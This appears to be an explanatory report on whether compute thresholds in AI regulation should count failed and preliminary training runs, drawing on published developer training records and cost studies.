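# Counting training compute: should a threshold include failed runs made before the final training run?

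## What does a training compute threshold measure?

A training compute threshold is the amount of arithmetic a developer can perform while training an artificial intelligence model before a law applies to the model or the developer. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California and New York both use 10^26. Developers rarely train only the model they release, though. They also run small tests, lose some runs to crashes, and sometimes abandon full-size attempts, all of which use computing too. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which computing counts toward a threshold as well as how high to set it.

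### How developers train a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and an architecture, which is a fixed scheme for combining those numbers with the input text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

The weights usually start out random. A computer feeds the model a batch of data, with any text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then measures the *loss*, which is how far the output was from the correct answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this with new batches, for weeks or months if the model is large.

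The first and traditionally the largest stage is *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. All later training is *post-training*, which includes *fine-tuning* and *reinforcement learning*. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

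The share of training compute used after pre-training has changed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at usually about 1% of pre-training compute, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures are now old, and a study with the same main title by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a less clear picture, with more of the gains coming from models that reason at length before answering and from training data generated by other models. The study also notes that DeepSeek was the only company making such reasoning models that had published much about how it divided its compute.

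During all of these stages, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. If the hardware fails, training can resume from the last checkpoint instead of from the beginning. A developer who dislikes how a run is going can also return to an earlier checkpoint and try something different. The history of a released model is therefore a tree in which one path leads to the weights that users get and the developer abandons the others.

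### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. About a thousand of these chips would need a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice, because no training run keeps its chips at peak speed.

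Nobody counts the operations one by one. Developers estimate them, and the European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, sets out the two usual ways of doing so. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. The formula suits large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

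One of the European Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Another model in the annex processed the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

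C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is *utilisation*, the share of that peak speed which the run achieves. The European Commission applies this to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds gives N × L = 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of about 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%:

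C ≈ (7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

The two methods should give about the same answer for a run in which nothing goes wrong, but a crash can make their answers differ. Suppose the hardware had failed while the 3.8-billion-parameter model was training, and the developer had restarted from a checkpoint 100 billion tokens back. The chips would process those tokens twice, and a count of chip-hours would include both passes. The first formula, applied to the planned 3.3 trillion tokens, would include only one. The difference is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × 10^11 ≈ 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 3% of the run's compute.

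A 3% discrepancy is unlikely to matter. The European Commission lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. Heim and Koessler observed that no standard method existed but were fairly unconcerned, because the compute used in the largest runs was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% discrepancy equals a little over two months of growth. But a developer who abandons one full-size run and then completes another has used twice the compute of the final run, a difference too large for any reasonable error margin to cover. Better measurement can't settle whether to count the abandoned run, because that depends on what the rule is meant to include.

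### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for how dangerous a model is, because they have no easy way to measure danger directly, especially before the model exists. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that loss falls fairly predictably as training compute rises. These regularities, called *scaling laws*, are the main evidence for using compute this way. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Each of these relationships is less reliable than the one before. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, still call compute "only a crude proxy" for capabilities, and a cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

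Their reasons for using it anyway are mostly practical. A developer can calculate compute easily, and can estimate it before training starts, because the first formula needs only the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. An outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the usage without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies. The threshold is hard to evade, at least in the sense that a developer who cuts the compute for a given design will generally end up with a weaker model. Estimates of risk and tests of capability would be closer to what regulators care about, but they are much harder to produce, and capability tests can't be run until there is a model.

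Erben and colleagues repeat most of this reasoning a year later. Heim co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first. Erben and colleagues add that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because some newer gains come from compute used after training, while the model is answering. Both papers also acknowledge that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to changes over time.

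These reasons do not all support the same way of counting runs. If compute matters because it tracks capability, it is natural to count only the compute that shaped the weights people will use, since scaling laws relate a model's performance to the compute of its own pre-training. If it matters because it tracks money, there is reason to count failed runs too, because an abandoned run costs as much as a successful one of the same size. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it may be unable to tell which runs failed. A developer can plan the size of a final run in advance, but can hardly predict how many attempts will fail first.

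Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer scrutiny, such as tests of what a model can do. The results would then determine what precautions the developer must take. EU law mostly follows this pattern. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, a passage from the Act's preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so to pose "systemic risk". The provider can contest this presumption when it notifies the Commission. The filter can also miss models, and under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are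 equivalent.

### The main thresholds

| Threshold | Where | What crossing it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | European Union | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| 10^26 operations | California | A public transparency report at release, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
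| 10^26 operations | New York (from January 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |

The 10^23 figure is less binding than the others. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act, and training compute above it indicates that a model is "general-purpose" if the model can also generate language, or turn text into images or video. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission allows that a model can meet these criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them. The duties at both EU thresholds can now be enforced with fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

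California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and that March New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act that largely matches it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both states, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, chiefly to publish and follow a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, includes the same 10^26 figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

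The level of the EU threshold is in dispute. Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best when they single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months and the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold. The official text still had 10^25 as of late July 2026. Counting earlier runs doesn't change coverage for a model whose final run alone is well past that number, but if the final run ends slightly below a threshold, counting them can determine whether the model is covered.

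### Which runs add up to the total?

Both formulas give the compute of a run, and the results can be added across several runs, but neither formula shows which runs to count. The legal texts give some guidance, but phrases such as "used for its training", in the EU's Article 51, can be read in more than one way. Suppose a developer trains twenty small models to choose a design, loses a large run to a fault, abandons a second because the results were poor, and releases the model from a third. The phrase could cover only the third run, or it could cover all of them, since the developer would not have arrived at the third run without the rest.

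The possible answers lie between two extremes. A *final-run rule* includes only the final training run, meaning the pre-training and later training whose results are present in the released model's weights. It excludes the small tests, the crashed run and the abandoned run. A *whole-project rule* includes all the computing the developer used to produce the model, including failed runs.

(There is a separate disagreement about stages within the final run. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, on the grounds that the scaling laws concern pre-training and that developers fine-tune the same model over and over. The EU and both states count post-training as well, and the final-run rule as defined here does too.)

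The rules adopted so far do not exactly match either extreme. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines call for providers to count computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The California Legislature and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) refer to "the original training run" and later modifications.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the final run and 5 × 10^25 on everything before it. The model falls below a threshold of 10^26 under the final-run rule but exceeds it, at 1.1 × 10^26, under the whole-project rule. The *counting multiplier* is the whole-project total divided by the final run's compute, here about 1.8. With that multiplier, the choice of rule would determine whether a model exceeds the threshold for every model whose final run used between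 about 5.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

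## What runs come before the final one, and which of them have failed?

*Preliminary runs* are the training runs a developer makes before the final one. They range from day-long tests on a single server to abandoned attempts at the full-size model. Few of their weights end up in the released model, but a small test that rules out a bad design has still done what the developer wanted. Some abandoned runs have also supplied weights to a released model. For counting compute, a *failed run* is one that crashed, diverged (its loss rose and stayed high), gave poor results or was abandoned, and whose weights are not in the released model.

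Sorting the computing by what becomes of the weights, and by what the developer learns, gives seven categories:

| Kind of computing | What happens to the weights | What the developer learns | Has it failed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small scaling experiments | Thrown away | How results change with size | Rarely |
| Ablations and hyperparameter sweeps | Thrown away | Which data and settings work best | Rarely, even if the change under test is a bad one |
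| Steps lost when hardware fails | Lost, and the developer repeats the steps | Almost nothing about the model | The hardware has, but the training hasn't |
| Steps undone after the loss spikes | Thrown away, back to an earlier checkpoint | Sometimes, that a setting needs to change | Yes, for that stretch |
| Full-size runs restarted from scratch | Thrown away | What went wrong | Yes |
| Finished models never released | Stored or deleted | Whatever tests of the model show | Depends on why the developer shelved it |
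| Abandoned runs whose checkpoint goes into a later model | Carried into the released model | What went wrong | In name only |

Lost steps and undone steps make up only part of a run, but they raise the same counting problem as a failed run, because the chips did the arithmetic and the weights it produced are gone.

Good records of early and failed runs are scarce. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's long account of training its small model SmolLM3, says that published research mostly shows what worked. The fullest accounts come from open projects and from Meta. Of the models they cover, only the largest Llama 3, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's 10^25 threshold. These accounts show what can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does at the companies with the largest models today.

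### Small experiments

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size of that Llama 3 model before training it. Meta set a series of compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and used each to train models of several sizes, with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters overall. On a fixed budget, a bigger model trains on fewer tokens, so an intermediate size gives the lowest loss. Meta fitted a curve to the losses at each budget, found its lowest point, and extended the trend in those lowest points to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The extended trend gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

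The largest of these experiments used less than a three-thousandth of the final run's compute. Meta also used them to forecast the final model's score on a benchmark of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. Llama 3 contains none of the weights from these experiments, but it would be odd to call the runs failures, since Meta got the numbers it wanted from them.

An *ablation* is a run that changes one part of the training recipe to see whether the change helps. A *sweep* tries several values of a *hyperparameter*, a setting chosen by the developer rather than learned by the model, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Choosing a single setting can take dozens of runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.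 To choose that model's batch size, the team did 54 runs on small models, testing nine learning rates for each combination of three widths and two batch sizes. The smaller batch gave a lower training loss at all three widths, though the results on held-out text were mixed, and the team halved the batch size it had planned.

Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The standard test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight chips about a day and a half. For questions about data, the company mostly used the full 3-billion-parameter design but stopped at 50 or 100 billion tokens instead of the final 11 trillion. One sweep mixed two collections of web text in five ratios. Another test began with 25% code in the training data, as an earlier paper recommended. Scores on English benchmarks dropped, and Hugging Face cut the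 share to 10%.

It would be misleading to count most of the runs in that web-text sweep as failures just because the model could use only one ratio. Hugging Face found that if a change hurts a small model, developers can confidently rule it out for a large one, whereas a change that helps a small model needs more testing. The sweep's disappointing results were therefore, if anything, more dependable than its good ones. Some small runs do fail in the ordinary sense. The K2-Horizon team reports the results of one learning-rate sweep for "completed runs" only, which implies that others didn't finish.

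Hugging Face also ran some ablations that started from the main run. It took a checkpoint from about 7 trillion tokens in and trained it for another 50 billion tokens on a changed mixture of data. Only those 50 billion tokens are extra, because the released model shares the earlier training. Counting the whole history of each branch would count the same 7 trillion tokens again every time.

### Steps lost and steps undone

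The chips in a large run work in lockstep, so the failure of one can stop all of them. Llama 3's largest model trained on up to 16,000 chips, and in one 54-day period Meta recorded 466 interruptions, about one every three hours. Meta had planned 47 of these, for maintenance and changes to the run. It attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the recoveries, and people had to do significant work only three times.

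After an interruption, the developer loses any steps taken since the last checkpoint, so the amount lost depends on how often the developer saves. (A step is one update of the weights from one batch of data.) The K2-Horizon team saved about every 250 steps in a main pre-training run of 450,000, so a crash could lose at most 0.06% of the run. Losing 10% would take 180 crashes, each just before a save. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that over 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training, so repeated steps and idle chips together took up less than 10%.

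Smaller and older runs could go less smoothly. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines, and from that number they estimated at least 70 automatic restarts as well.

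Runs are also interrupted for reasons other than broken chips. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, started training its 32-billion-parameter model on "preemptible" chips, which the cloud provider can take back at any time. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), recovery from this was nearly automatic. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that an error while saving corrupted a 120-billion-parameter model's checkpoint at step 3,009, so the next stage of training had to start from step 2,909. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware was enough to resolve 22.7% of failures. Replacing hardware takes longer, but the delay adds no training compute because the chips are idle. Either way, the run loses the steps since the last checkpoint.

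In all these cases the lost training was usually sound, and the developer repeats it to recover the run's progress. After a *loss spike*, a sudden jump in the loss, the developer deliberately discards steps. When OPT-175B's loss diverged, Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and continued from there. They also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. These repairs partly determined OPT-175B's final learning rates, so the discarded steps affected later training even though their weights were not kept.

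Only some loss spikes lead to a rollback. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier model, the K2 team explains that it left narrow spikes alone but undid wide ones because it had seen wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's later performance. For K2-Horizon, a program checked the recent losses every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above one limit for ten steps in a row and peaked above a higher limit, the program restarted training from the last checkpoint before the spike began. Engineers could go back further by hand.

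The team training the largest K2-Horizon model rolled pre-training back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training resumed from step 199,500, but the loss kept spiking at almost the same place. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared about a thousand steps later. Training then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and the spikes stopped only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team calls the sequence of steps that led to the final model the "accepted trajectory". In the first half of pre-training, 184 of the 267 spikes it counted were on branches outside that trajectory, though the count includes spikes from repeated runs over the same steps.

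A large final run does not necessarily mean that a lot of training was undone. Meta reports few loss spikes and no interventions to correct divergence for the largest Llama 3 model, which used far more compute than either OPT-175B or K2-Horizon. A regulator therefore couldn't safely estimate the amount of undone training from the size of the final run.

### Full-size runs that developers restart, replace or reuse

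Hugging Face launched the main SmolLM3 run three times. The first launch slowed down within hours because of problems with storage and the program that fed in the data. The second seemed healthy for two days, with the loss falling and benchmark scores rising. But after about 1 trillion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model was doing worse than the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had at the same stage. Hugging Face could compare the two because it had kept intermediate checkpoints of SmolLM2.

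Hugging Face had already tested nearly everything that differed between the two projects. The main exception was *tensor parallelism*, a way of splitting each layer of a model across several chips, which SmolLM3 needed and its predecessor had not. Hugging Face trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model with the splitting and another without, and the split version performed worse. Both chips in each pair were using the same random seed to set their starting weights, so weights that should have been independent were correlated. Hugging Face fixed this, tested the fix, and restarted training from scratch. The abandoned run had used 1 trillion tokens, about a tenth as many as the final run.

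This is as clear a failed run as any in the public record, but it would probably have produced a working model. Hugging Face expected that model to perform about as well as SmolLM2 while costing almost twice as much to train. "Failed" here meant that the model wasn't good enough for the money, compared with the available alternatives. Diagnosing the problem also took several more runs, and it isn't obvious whether to count them with the failed run or with the ablations.

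Developers can often fix problems without restarting a run. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a system for finding and fixing them while a single pre-training run continues. The revised settings reduced but did not eliminate an imbalance in the load on different parts of the model. A developer who works this way will have fewer abandoned runs to count, but some operations in the final run will have been less productive than they could have been.

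Marin took a middle course when its 32-billion-parameter model became unstable. The loss had spiked from early on, and by step 80,000, after 2.679 trillion tokens, the project could no longer control the spikes. Marin says it first tried rebuilding the records of past steps kept by the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), and then tried a different optimiser. Each attempt went wrong after a few thousand steps, and Marin discarded both. It concluded that the design was at fault and switched to one with an extra normalisation step in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Marin summed up its attitude in a log of the repair as "No flop left behind", and it loaded the old weights from step 80,000 into the new design instead of starting over. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and stopped spiking.

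Marin reports 6.437 trillion training tokens for the released model, and about 42% of those come from the unstable run. A count that starts at the switch to the new design would miss them. But those tokens shaped the released weights, so they belong to the final run even under a narrow rule that counts only that run. Whether the law treats reused weights this way is a separate question.

Near the end, Marin also replaced a finished stage. In a *cooldown*, the last stage of pre-training, the developer gradually lowers the learning rate, often while training on better data. Marin's first cooldown, Bison, ran for 1.074 trillion tokens. The resulting model averaged 63.0 across 19 benchmarks, just below the 63.2 of OLMo 2 32B, a comparable open model. Marin then discovered that the training data had included questions from one of the mathematics benchmarks and had been poorly shuffled. It went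 back to step 160,000 and ran a second cooldown, Mantis, which produced the released model, with an average of 65.2.

Of the models in these records, Bison comes closest to a finished model that its developer chose not to release, though it shared every stage but the last with the model that replaced it. Developers have little reason to publish accounts of models they shelve. It is also hard to call Bison a failure, since it was about as good as a model that another developer did release. The official total of 6.437 trillion tokens excludes both Bison, which would add 17%, and the short rescue attempts.

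A run's category can change after it ends. During post-training, Meta averaged the weights of Llama 3 models from experiments with different data and hyperparameters. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for tasks such as web search and scientific reasoning, and merged them into one. Some of these runs would have looked like ablations at the time, but their weights went into the released models. Marin's unstable run started as the main run, then seemed to have failed, and later became the first part of the final model. A developer can therefore apply a rule that excludes failed runs only after deciding which weights to keep.

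### When the formula decides what counts

Repeated steps are the easiest of these categories to include or exclude by accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, and that faults and spikes make it repeat 10% of the steps. The parameter formula, applied to the final token count, gives:

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × (1.6 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

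The chips actually processed 17.6 trillion tokens. Suppose there were 16,000 of them, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation. Without any repeats they would have needed 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. With the repeats they ran for 1.65 million seconds, and the hardware formula gives:

C ≈ 16,000 × (1.65 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP

The first estimate is below the EU's 10^25 threshold and the second is above it. Both calculations are correct, and the 10% gap between them is well within the 30% error that the European Commission allows. The developer's choice of formula determines whether repeated steps count, though the developer may never have considered that question.

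Whether the hardware formula counts the repeated steps depends on how the developer calculates utilisation. The 40% in the example is the chips' speed while they were running, as a share of their maximum speed, and it includes steps whose results were later lost. A developer could instead divide the operations behind the final model by the most that the chips could have done in 1.65 million seconds. That gives a utilisation of about 36%, which brings the formula's total back down to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who sees only the formula and the result can't tell which method the developer used.

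The hardware formula can also overcount compute. A web page on Meta's model, *OPT-175B*, gives its training compute as 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the speed of each chip as 147 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, training would have taken about 33 days, but it took 63 from start to finish. Multiplying 992 chips by 63 days at full speed gives about 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice the reported figure. Some of the difference may come from steps the engineers repeated, but some comes from time when the chips were idle, waiting for repairs. Separating the two requires logs of when the chips were running and which steps the developer kept.

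Outsiders usually have only the published token count, which tends to leave out repeated steps. *K2-Horizon* gives 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest model's main pre-training, which is the batch size multiplied by the step numbers at which the two phases ended. A step that the team ran forty times counts only once in that total. The loss curve in *K2-V2* also omits the stretches of training that restarts erased. An analyst who puts such figures into the parameter formula will get an estimate close to what a final-run rule would give, even if they didn't mean to apply that rule.

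## How much computing goes into runs other than the final one?

At three AI companies, final training runs accounted for between about a tenth and a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. Developers of open models publish chip time or electricity use instead of dollars, and the final runs' share of those totals ranges from under a fifth to about two-thirds. All these totals combine failed runs with a lot of work that went as planned, and none are in FLOP, the unit the thresholds use.

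### What three companies spent

The company figures come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. *R&D compute* is all the computing a company uses for research and development rather than to serve customers. Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs of each company's released models would have cost and divided that by the company's spending on R&D compute. The final runs' share was 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million.

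Companies rarely disclose such totals. MiniMax and Z.ai did so because they were about to sell shares on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange, where both listed in January 2026. Epoch AI derived OpenAI's total indirectly, from press reports on the company's cloud bills, which cover all of its computing because OpenAI owned few chips in 2024.

A company pays to train a model some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released between October 2024 and September 2025. This matching is rough because a final run can take place inside the spending window while its model comes out after the release window closes. The cost of that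 run is then included in total spending but left out of the final-run share. At a company whose budget is growing quickly, this would tend to make final runs look like a smaller share of spending than they are.

The final runs also had to be priced, since Epoch AI's database of models records FLOP. Denain and Wu used the hardware formula in reverse:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (H × U × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

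An Nvidia H800 chip has a peak speed (H) of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation (U), it performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real utilisation or price. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The same 10^24 FLOP costs $1.2 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price. Reinforcement learning is even harder to price because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. The study gives utilisation for reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement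 learning more expensive and so raise the share going to final runs.

To estimate the combined effect of these unknowns, Denain and Wu ran a simulation that drew values at random 50,000 times. In each draw, they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market at the time. Errors therefore don't average out across models, which seems right but makes the final ranges wide.

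The study's text gives ranges only for MiniMax, and they are very wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, because MiniMax had disclosed too little about it to estimate its compute precisely. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. The top of that interval is well above the roughly $32 million that a 22.6% share implies for all of MiniMax's final runs combined. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% figure is a lower bound because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but couldn't remove the research behind them.

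This weakens the study's most interesting comparison. A company behind the frontier can copy what has worked elsewhere, or train on the outputs of a stronger model, so it should need fewer experiments for each final run. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. But Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share would also be close to OpenAI's if Hailuo 02 had taken little compute to train. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

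The finding that final runs account for a minority of spending is much more reliable. At Z.ai, their share is probably below 12.3%, because the disclosed total covers only fees paid to outside computing services and leaves out the cost of Z.ai's own hardware.

The rest of the budget includes experiments at various scales, generating training data with other models, basic research and models that the companies never released. Some of this work may have nothing to do with the models released that year. OpenAI's total is about 10.4 times its final-run spending, but this ratio is an average over the company's whole research programme and doesn't mean that each model needed ten times the compute of its final run.

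### Newer disclosures

The 9.6% figure for OpenAI is also old. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, including compute for serving users. The split between experiments and final runs could have changed a lot in either direction.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes compute allocation as one of three things that the public should be able to track, but it measures the split between safety research and other work. Safety accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Safety experiments and failed pre-training runs both count as R&D compute, and neither percentage helps to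 separate final runs from the rest. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's total spending has a category for R&D compute but none for final runs.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported. Without a matching total for experiments, this figure does not give the ratio of experimental to training compute.

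### Records for individual models

Published training costs usually cover only the final run. The best-known example is DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, which the company says excludes earlier research and ablations. A few open developers have also published the remaining costs.

Hugging Face gives the clearest account, for SmolLM3. The main pre-training run took 276,480 chip-hours, and ablations and debugging took another 161,280, or 58% as much. Ablations before and during the run took 115,200 of those additional hours, and the abandoned run and the search for its bug took the other 46,080. These figures leave out post-training, and Hugging Face started with a recipe that had already worked for a smaller model, so 58% is probably low for a project with more to work out.

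The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data and code, has produced two such accounts. The earlier one, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), measured the electricity used for the institute's OLMo models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Development took 813 runs and used 459 megawatt-hours, which added about 50% to the 913 megawatt-hours used by the "final training runs".

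The 913 megawatt-hours include about 84 used to train six models that the institute built for internal experiments and never released. Most of them are tiny, but one has 7 billion parameters. Counting them as development raises the addition from 50% to 66%, which shows how much these ratios depend on what a developer calls final. They also depend on the unit, since in chip-hours development was 680,000 of 1.65 million, an addition of 70%.

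*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an ordinary version and a version that reasons at length before answering. Development took 6.85 million of the project's 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82%, so the whole project used 5.6 times as much chip time as the final runs.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (chip-hours) | Development (chip-hours) | Development's share |
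| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and choice of data mixture | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |

(Mid-training is a shorter stage after the bulk of pre-training, on more carefully chosen data.)

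As a share of all electricity used, development went from about a third to 81%. That is a much bigger jump than the one described in the 2026 paper, from about 50% of the total to 82%, because the 50% in the 2025 paper was relative to the final runs.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra stages, each of which needs its own experiments, but this can only be part of the explanation. Development took 68.5% of the pre-training chip-hours for Olmo 3, compared with 41% of the whole project's chip-hours for the earlier models. The institute was evidently doing more experiments within pre-training as well.

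The 82% figure leaves out the computing that produced synthetic training data. The institute generated that data on a different supercomputer with different chips, so the hours can't simply be added together, but the estimated carbon emissions can. Data generation emitted an estimated 675 tonnes, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs. With data generation included, 84% of the emissions from computing came from something other than final runs.

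The table below combines the company and model figures. The third column is the total divided by the figure for the final runs, which would equal the counting multiplier if dollars, chip-hours and electricity were all exactly proportional to FLOP.

| Developer or model | Final runs' share | Total ÷ final runs | Unit | What the rest includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10.4 | Dollars | All other R&D compute: experiments, data generation, basic research, unreleased models, failed runs |
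| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | 8.1 | Dollars | The same, but not work on Z.ai's own hardware |
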